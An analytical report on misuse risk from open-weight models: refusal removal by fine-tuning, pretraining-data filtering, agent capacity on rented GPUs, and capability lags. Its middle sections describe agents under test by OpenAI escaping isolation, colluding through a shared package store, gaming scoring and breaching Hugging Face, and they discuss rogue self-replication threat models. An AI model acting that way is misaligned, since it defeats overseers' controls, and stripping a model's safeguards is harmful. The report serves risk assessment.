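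OpenAI got a similar result with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while maintaining its scores on general tests of ability. An attacker could therefore make the model compliant without making it less capable.

Some open-weight models will attempt dangerous tasks without being altered. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which could serve both research and weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of them, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

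When an open-weight model does refuse harmful requests, a user often needs no GPUs for fine-tuning, because they can download a version from which someone else has already removed the safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of these deliberately altered versions on the download site Hugging Face. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, tested models for terrorist misuse in a 2026 pilot and found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on altered open-weight versions.

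By the marginal-risk test, the availability of rented GPUs adds little risk here. The price is so low that limiting small rentals would stop few people, and everyone who downloads the result can use one person's work.

How much harm follows depends on what the model knows, because a model that is willing to help may not be much use. The UK AI Security Institute put 14 models through 20,000 tests on long tasks that resemble real crimes. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the institute found text-based models gave little practical help with fraud, although "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with their safeguards in place.

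### Adding dangerous skill

OpenAI's study is the most detailed public attempt to find out how much skill an attacker could add to an open-weight model. Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make its larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

The imagined attacker in this test has technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. At the median price, a million dollars rents 300 H100s for about six weeks. The test therefore covers roughly what a well-funded group could do with one small lot of GPUs.

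For biology, the team used reinforcement learning to train the model on specialist questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and let it search the web as it worked. For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into deliberately weak software. The team then compared both versions with o3, which was one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. It also compared the biology version with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

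| Test | What it measures | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published procedures | Below o3 and human experts |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Below o3, above the rough expert score of 20% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in unpublished procedures | Below o3, above the other open-weight models |
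| Professional capture-the-flag | Hard hacking puzzles | Below o3, and a gain within the margin of error |
| Cyber ranges | Multi-step attacks on a simulated network | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

On four more biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, for example, a High model would give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. Because the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall, Wallace and colleagues placed it below High too. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological risk from open models without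 advancing the frontier.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web search. The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. The hacking model gained little from either change, since gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks and web search rarely helped. Its mistakes came from weaknesses in general ability, such as wasting time on slow jobs, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Brief extra training on hacking puzzles did not fix these weaknesses.

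### How far to trust a developer's own test

OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a reassuring answer. It also had better training software than almost any attacker, knew the model thoroughly and tried several methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple tools and that their data were small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. They also did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training. Given time and expert help, an attacker could make up for the lack of data more easily than match OpenAI's software or knowledge of the model.

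A failed attempt to make a model dangerous gives only a lower limit on the worst case, because someone with better data or a better method might get further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour when people can tamper with it.

The comparison with rival open models has a different weakness. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rivals, so it probably underestimated them and overstated gpt-oss's advance over them. That error is on the side of caution, but a small advance over rivals does not guarantee safety. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to the High level without any one of them standing out.

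Independent tests of 2026 models, such as SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, have mostly examined what a model will do as released or after someone removes its refusals. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked together on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. They could run only some of their tests because of how they had to host the model, and they based their estimate of its overall ability on one benchmark, which left a wide margin of error.

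These tests are valuable because the testers had no stake in the release. But they do not replace OpenAI's experiment, because testing the released model doesn't show how much a determined attacker could add. OpenAI's experiment is also limited, since it covers only one model and compares it with the competing models of August 2025.

### Building safeguards into the weights

If refusals are this easy to remove, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by filtering the text a model learns from. They used a list of key terms to flag documents that might concern biological threats, then used a small language model to select which of those to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the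 model. A stricter version discarded every document the list flagged, about 8% of the pre-training documents.

Researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, then tried to teach the filtered versions what the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and filtering caused no measurable loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The models also remained resistant after fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology. That kind of fine-tuning quickly undid "circuit breaking", one of the best earlier methods, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

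The protection has gaps. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues tested only small models, using multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for real threats.

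O'Brien and colleagues point out that the resistance is also modest in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more for very little money, and the whole attack took the 34 GPU-hours worked out above. Even if a defence made an attack a hundred times as expensive, someone who can rent one server could still afford it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing single words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. These ratios measure how much the model failed to learn, not how much computing an attacker would need to put the knowledge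 back.

Rathi and Radford tested that separately. Undoing their best method took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pre-training. Document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as much to undo. The two studies differ in subject, model size and the safeguard they compare against, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it suggests that a tenfold advantage is not guaranteed. More worryingly for future models, the fine-tuning needed to undo any of these methods was a smaller share of pre-training compute in larger models.

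*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted subject. In a test on a billion-parameter model, again with medicine as the stand-in, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the advantage of filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* models could disappear or even reverse in short fine-tuning runs. Those runs were about a thirtieth as long as the longest in *Deep Ignorance*, so they don't show how the models would compare under longer attacks. But they undermine the idea that a model is safe because it never saw the dangerous text.

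There is less evidence that filtering works in commercial models. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. Developers of specialised biological models have removed viral genomes or proteins from their data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning has since improved some dual-use abilities of one such model, Evo 2, though nobody can tell how much the filter had achieved without an unfiltered version for comparison. Bengio and colleagues list the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards as a key gap in the evidence.

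Filtering is probably worth using in future open models because it takes few resources and seems to make tampering harder. But it only helps when developers choose to use it, and it does nothing about models already released.

### Data, skill and laboratory work

An attacker who wants to add knowledge to a model must first collect it, and O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the main obstacle. The research collection they used holds about 24,000 documents. Its creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, more than 1,700 times the $115 of computing in the fine-tuning run, even though the material is meant to be fairly harmless. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to find and take an expert to recognise. Wallace and colleagues also say that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have.

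An expert may have that knowledge but less need of the model. People usually worry most about novices, for whom a chatbot would replace years of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it can do so in a laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without a teacher, through tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet without AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. That is roughly the help a novice would get from an open-weight model of the same quality without its safeguards.

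Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

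The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because the trial tested models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's ability to use them are improving. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and were given their materials, and obtaining those would be a serious obstacle outside a trial. The fairest reading is that AI gave novices modest help in 2025 and that hands-on work was still the harder part. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published.

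More GPUs would not have helped these participants. In OpenAI's study, using extra computing to have many copies of the model vote on each answer did not improve results on the biology questions either.

Hacking requires no laboratory work, so the model's own ability matters more. In 2025, the fine-tuned gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack when it had no hints. A year later, Kimi K3 completed one without modification, according to TechInformed. The tests were different, but the results suggest that an attacker can gain more by waiting for a better open-weight model than by fine-tuning an old one.

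Attackers can also make up for a weak model by trying many times. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. That many failures would probably expose an attacker on a live system, but nobody would notice them on a private copy of open-source software. In that case, the attacker needs GPUs more for running the model hundreds of times than for altering it.

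## Running finished models on scattered GPUs

Slow connections between servers hardly matter for running hundreds of copies of a finished model, because the copies don't need to communicate with each other. The main requirement is that each server has enough memory for a whole copy.

### How many agents fit on 100 servers

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, only about 128 more than the weights need.

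The spare memory limits how many jobs the server can do at once, because the model has to store some intermediate results for every token in each job's text. Without them, it would have to redo the same calculations whenever it added a token. Kimi K2.5 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. If it is working from 50,000 tokens of instructions, files and earlier steps, the stored results take up 3.5 gigabytes.

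The number of agents on 100 servers follows from this:

1. Suppose other temporary data take a quarter of the spare 128 gigabytes, leaving 96.
2. At 3.5 gigabytes each, 27 agents fit on one server.
3. A hundred servers have room for 2,700.

Moonshot publishes most of Kimi K2.5's weights at 4 bits, which reduces them to about 600 gigabytes and leaves far more room.

| Precision of the weights | Memory to spare per server | Agents per server | Agents on 100 servers |
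|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 128 gigabytes | 27 | 2,700 |
| 4 bits | 528 gigabytes | 113 | 11,300 |

The agents would also work at a useful speed. To write one token for every agent, the GPUs need to read their full memory at most once. Nvidia rates an H200's memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, so eight of them could read all 1,128 gigabytes of their memory about 34 times a second. If real software reaches half that speed, each agent writes 17 tokens a second, or about 60,000 an hour.

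These figures are rough. An agent that keeps 200,000 tokens in context needs four times as much memory, so a quarter as many would fit. But an agent waiting for a program to finish doesn't need the GPUs, so other agents could use them in the meantime.

At the median H100 price of $3.39 an hour, the 800 GPUs in 100 servers would cost about $65,000 a day. H200s cost more, but many companies and criminal groups could afford a day even at twice the price. With 4-bit weights, one agent costs about 24 cents an hour at the H100 price.

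The largest open-weight models no longer fit on a single H200 server. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so each copy needs at least two servers with a fast link between them. Some of the smallest rentals are therefore too small to run it, but a block of a few hundred GPUs could still hold many copies.

### Splitting one copy across the internet

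Someone who has only smaller machines must divide a single copy of the model among them. Suppose eight machines in different cities each hold an eighth of Kimi K2.5's layers. Generation is slow because every token requires eight internet transfers in a row, and the model cannot start on the next token until the last machine has finished the current one. Bandwidth is not the bottleneck, since each machine passes on only 7,168 numbers per token, or about 14 kilobytes.

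With a latency of 100 milliseconds per crossing, each token takes at least 0.8 seconds. A 1,000-token answer takes more than 13 minutes, compared with about one minute on a single server. Splitting the individual layers would be much slower, because two exchanges in each of 61 layers add up to about 12 seconds per token.

Many agents can share such a chain, with each machine working on a different agent's token, so total output could still be respectable. That might be enough for large batches of jobs left running overnight, but it suits agents badly because they often take hundreds of steps and must finish each one before starting the next. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers were already working on decentralised inference. For now, anyone who can rent whole servers has little reason to use it.

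### Two groups of agents at work

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The evaluation non-profit METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

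METR thinks the agents reached milestones as a group that none could have reached alone. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to cheat the automatic scoring. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gain information for the others, and one agent with an unusually large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warns that this may have introduced errors.

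The models behind the agents ran on systems that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's technical report places the tests in its internal research environment and says that on 25 July the company stopped all inference with the main model involved. That model, an unreleased research system, accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest. The agents ran code on outside machines, including 41 of Hugging Face's, and used others to store files and relay requests, but the models themselves did not run there. The incident is therefore evidence of what hundreds of agents can do together, but it provides little evidence about whether scattered GPUs could host them.

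OpenAI said the models had "spent a substantial amount of inference compute", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. If the models used as much memory as the 4-bit version of Kimi K2.5, seven servers would have been enough for the 700 attackers. That estimate is probably too low, because OpenAI's models may be much larger and the 700 emerged from a much bigger group. On the same memory assumption, running 20,000 agents at once would take about 177 servers.

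The other case used an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how Prime Intellect had agents rewrite its coding tool in another programming language over two weeks. One agent divided up the work and wrote no product code. Each task then went through four others, which planned, wrote, reviewed and tested the change. Automatic tests compared the new program with the old one, so the agents could find many of their own mistakes without a person checking every step.

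The company counts 2,209 agents, but they probably did not all work at the same time. It ran them from two ordinary servers that could each support "over 100" at once, so a better guess is that 200 or somewhat more were working at any one time. By the estimate above, 200 agents would fit on two to eight GPU servers if GLM-5.3 needs about as much memory as Kimi K2.5.

The project's token count offers a way to check whether memory is really the main limit. The agents got through 228.7 billion tokens in two weeks, or about 189,000 a second. That is some 950 a second for each of 200 agents, far more than a model can write, so most of the total must be text that the model read. Much of it was probably the same text again, since agents typically resend their history at every step. Reading takes computing power:

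1. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, reading a token takes 64 billion operations.
2. With 27 agents, a server would have to read about 26,000 tokens a second, which takes 1.6×10¹⁵ operations.
3. That is a tenth of the server's peak 8-bit speed of 1.6×10¹⁶.

So 27 agents would not overload the server, even with the extra work of long texts. With 113 agents, the same reading would take more than 40% of peak speed, which is hard to sustain. The estimate of 113 agents therefore works only if the server keeps its earlier results and rarely rereads the same text.

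Prime Intellect's agents used GLM-5.3 through the company's own inference service, which it was advertising, so this does not demonstrate scattered capacity either. But anyone can download the model, and the arrangement does not require the GPUs to be in one place. It mainly requires a task whose results a program can check, which is true of much of hacking but not of most laboratory biology.

Hosting a model privately also helped defenders against the July attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. Running the model in-house kept stolen credentials in the records inside the company.

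### Spending more computing on each task

A renter can use a fixed set of GPUs to run many agents or to apply more computing to one problem. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a shift towards using more computing to run models could profoundly affect AI governance. A threshold based on training compute becomes less reliable if people can raise a model's performance after training.

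Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a later version of the argument, estimates that using ten times as much inference compute on a task improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might therefore match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times the usual inference compute. By this estimate, that much extra inference is worth between 81 and 10,000 times the training compute, a range that includes the thousandfold difference in this example.

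Three hundred H100s could train the smaller model in this example in 100 days. The extra inference is also feasible if the user has only a few important questions. Scaling a 1,000-token answer up 10,000 times takes 10 million tokens. One server running 113 agents at 17 tokens a second each could generate these in about an hour and a half, provided the work divides into separate attempts. Doing this for every request from a million customers would be infeasible.

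This has opposite effects on different kinds of misuse. Ord thinks open or stolen weights become somewhat less valuable to people who want to use a model widely, because they still have to pay for inference. But someone who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about a biological weapon, could get them from a wider range of models, so small lots of GPUs matter more for this kind of misuse.

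However, Ord reports that performance often stops improving after a few orders of magnitude more computing, and that getting further takes substantial research. Developers keep raising this limit, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. The gains are greatest when a program can check the answer or the task has many steps. Consistent with this, Wallace and colleagues found that repeated attempts helped gpt-oss with hacking puzzles, but having many copies vote did not help with biology questions.

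In the 2026 ExploitGym tests, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. Some of these tasks are impossible as set, so the result reflects the limits of the test as much as those of the models. The more computing time OpenAI gave the models, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. Of the tasks discussed there, 93% came from the unsolved set. A short test of the same models could have missed this behaviour.

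These results support Ord's claim that training compute leaves out something important, but they don't test his exchange rate between training and inference. That rate also depends on software. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute improved the instructions and tools it gave one model, and the model then needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. An attacker with good software could do the same work with far fewer GPUs.

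Ord wants to keep training thresholds. The models trained with the most compute also improve with extra inference, so they are still likely to be the most capable.

### AI systems that pay for their own computing

So far, a person or company has chosen to run the agents and paid for them. METR's 2024 "rogue replication" threat model described AI systems that run and fund themselves. They would obtain copies of their own weights, bring in money, spend it on computing power and multiply. Authorities could find it hard to shut down a population spread over many small, hidden clusters. In that scenario, scattered capacity would keep the systems running.

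*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue covers its costs, including inference and storage. This is hard for a large model at the start, when few agents share the cost of running it. A single copy of Kimi K2.5 occupies a whole server, which would cost about $650 a day at the H100 price and could support up to 113 agents. One agent alone would have to earn $27 an hour to cover that cost, while 113 agents would have to earn only 24 cents an hour each. A smaller model would cost less to run but would probably be worse at earning money.

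Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, set out a theory of when such a population would grow. They begin with agents that each try to add others on their own. Let N be the number of agents and q the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds. A success adds κ agents on average. An attempt takes a time τ, during which the population loses a share μ of its members, perhaps because their money runs out or somebody finds them. Then:

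τ × dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. If each success adds two agents and a fifth of the population disappears each period, q must exceed 10%. If q is 5%, the population shrinks by about a tenth per period, whatever its starting size.

Collaboration changes this, because a larger group may be more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka replace q with p(N), the chance that the whole group succeeds in a joint attempt. They assume that success becomes more likely as the group does more useful work, with diminishing returns. In simplified form, if a lone agent succeeds 5% of the time:

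p(N) = 1 − 0.95 × N^(−s)

The parameter s measures how much each increase in the number of agents raises the success rate. The population starts to grow at a 10% success rate, which takes about 15 agents if s is 0.02 and about 223 if s is 0.01. A population below the required size dies out, while a larger one grows even though its individual agents are no more capable.

So a test of ten agents could be reassuring even if a thousand would behave quite differently. But halving s raised the threshold 15-fold, and nobody has measured s well in real systems. Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a framework for discussion, not a source of precise predictions. The model also assumes that computing power doesn't run short and that larger populations are no easier to detect. Both assumptions probably make growth look too easy, because GPUs are in short supply and providers watch for fraud.

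Tests suggest that AI systems are acquiring some of the skills they would need to self-replicate. The UK AI Security Institute measured models' success on 11 evaluations of these skills. The best model of early 2023 scored below 5%, and by the summer of 2025 two models scored above 60%. The institute still judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

The tests score each part of the problem separately and, where possible, use simulated versions of services such as cloud and payment companies. AISI therefore treats failure as more informative than success, because a model that cannot do the parts probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. Models did best at obtaining computing power, so access to small rentals was probably not the main obstacle in 2025.

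The Hugging Face incident makes the concern more realistic in one respect, since the agents got past controls on their internet access and used outside machines without permission. But they were trying to pass a test, and they did not pay for or supply the computing that kept them running. Their activity dropped sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July. A self-sustaining population would have to obtain that computing itself, and the incident is no evidence that it could.

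### What limits inference in small lots

Large sites have an economic advantage because more users can share each stored copy of a model. On a single server, Kimi K2.5's 8-bit weights fill almost 90% of the memory. If 16 servers with fast links share one copy, the weights fill less than 6% of their combined memory, leaving the rest for running agents. The table shows the results of the earlier calculation for both arrangements.

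| Precision of the weights | Agents per server, one copy on each | Agents per server, 16 servers sharing a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 27 | 228 |
| 4 bits | 113 | 234 |

This saving is large at 8 bits and twofold at 4 bits, and it doesn't require a giant data centre. Sixteen servers contain 128 GPUs, fewer than many small lots do, and adding more servers hardly helps because the weights already take up so little of the memory. The disadvantage falls mainly on people who rent servers one at a time.

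Big providers also buy chips and electricity in bulk, and their customers in different time zones keep the GPUs busy all day. These advantages help explain why ordinary businesses usually buy access to a model instead of hosting one, but they matter less to someone who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring and needs the model for only a few weeks.

The size of the operation is a stricter limit. A 300-GPU lot makes up 37 complete servers, which could run about 4,200 agents if each server held a 4-bit copy of Kimi K2.5. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. A small lot therefore cannot match a leading company's total output, even with an equally good model.

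Running 100,000 agents would take about 885 servers, or 7,080 GPUs, and cost roughly $580,000 a day at the H100 price. The renter would need about 24 lots of 300 GPUs. Unlike splitting up training, splitting this work across lots loses almost no efficiency, because the lots never have to synchronise. The obstacles are the cost and the difficulty of finding so many GPUs without attracting attention.

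Using more computing on each task means fewer agents can run at once on the same GPUs. If a weaker model needs 100 times the usual inference to do a job well enough, GPUs that could run 4,200 agents at normal effort can run only about 42. Those 42 may be plenty for finding one serious flaw in a widely used program, but they are very few for a fraud campaign that has to hold thousands of conversations at once.

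## How far small budgets lag the frontier and whether the lag protects

A few GPUs are only as useful to an attacker as the best model they can run on them, which they can either train themselves or download. Models trained on scattered GPUs are currently years behind the best closed models, while the leading open-weight models are only months behind.

### Why a given capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat the cost of training as two conversions. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on chips, and operations produce performance, at a rate that depends on training methods:

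performance = A(H(money))

Hardware and algorithms have both improved quickly, so the cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

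Each year, these gains lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can afford to reach it (the access effect). They also improve the model that a given sum of money buys (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagine a new skill that appears once models pass a certain level of performance. The largest investor reaches that level first. After further gains, a mid-sized company reaches it, and eventually an individual does too, but by then the largest investor is far past it.

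The performance effect raises what every budget can achieve, so it keeps the leaders ahead without widening their lead. Their lead widens because they raise their spending faster than anyone else and keep their best methods secret. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, over 20 times as much as GPT-3. The lead shrinks on tasks with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and more computing power barely helps.

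Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in the largest investors' models and then spread. Overseeing those investors can therefore address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

### How long a small budget takes to catch up

Suppose a developer spends the same amount every year, and today's frontier run costs G times as much. Each year a dollar buys h times as many operations, and better methods cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of a. After t years, the cost of matching today's frontier has fallen by a factor of (h × a)^t. The developer can afford it once that factor equals G, so:

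t = log G / log(h × a)

Sastry and colleagues found that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, or grows by a factor of 1.32 to 1.41 a year. The table uses a middle value of 1.37. The gap between Covenant-72B and Grok 4 is roughly 1,000-fold.

| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly gain with hardware | Delay for a 1,000-fold gap | Delay for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
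| 3 times | 4.1 times | 4.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 times | 8.2 times | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 times | 22 times | 2.2 years | 9 months |
| 60 times | 82 times | 1.6 years | 6 months |

The customer in the earlier example, who spends $81 million on scattered H100s for 100 days, gets the equivalent of 30 to 150 times less computing than Grok 4 used. By the same formula, the delay is 2.4 to 3.5 years if methods improve threefold a year, and 1.1 to 1.6 years if they improve 16-fold.

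The traditional estimate is that the computing needed for a given result falls threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three versions of this estimate. Epoch AI found that the computing needed halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold from the prices of open models.

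The two highest rates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, the paper takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to them to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median of these lines is a 16-fold drop per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment is 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold. A 1,000-fold gap would take about ten years to close at the low end of that range and a little over one year at the high end.

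The sixfold rate is an intermediate value and does not come from a study, but it fits the range in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which estimates that the requirement falls "several times" a year and possibly tenfold or more.

The estimates differ partly because the older ones mostly cover pre-training, whereas the 2025 analysis also includes everything done to a model afterwards, such as training it to reason. The 2025 analysis also measures only how fast developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. If newer models are tuned more closely to the tests, they will look more efficient than they are. Epoch AI warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also thinks most of the progress may come from better data. That would matter to small developers,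 because they can learn about a new algorithm from a paper but would still have to obtain the data.

The formula also assumes that every developer gets the same gains. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some inventions, including the Transformer, save proportionally more computing in larger runs, so they help rich developers most. The formula also leaves out the experiments developers need to do before they know what to put in the final run. AI companies spend most of their computing on these experiments.

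Training over slow connections lengthens the lag. If it takes six times as much compute to get the same model, the lag grows by 1.3 years when methods improve threefold a year, or by seven months when they improve 16-fold a year.

### Measured lags

Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released two years and eight months earlier, in July 2023. Llama 2 70B wasn't the best model of its time. GPT-4 had come out four months before it, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1×10²⁵ operations, about 25 times as many as Llama 2 70B. So Covenant-72B was probably more than three years behind the frontier.

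This comparison also tests whether small developers get the average gain from better methods. At a gain of threefold a year, Covenant-72B should have needed about 19 times less computing than Llama 2 70B, but it used only 1.75 times less. Slow connections may account for part of the shortfall, and Lidin and colleagues compared the models before any further training, which leaves out some recent progress. Still, the result suggests the formula is optimistic for a small team.

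Open-weight models from established companies are much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI measures general ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average. By May 2026, it found a four-month lag for the period since January, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

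The lag on hacking is longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released about seven months earlier. AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence because there are few of them.

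The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found a similar lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest measurements, which cover hacking and a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Ability | Measured by | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | Best models up to October 2025 | 3 months |
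| General | Epoch AI | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Lyptus Research | Open models as a group | 5.7 months |
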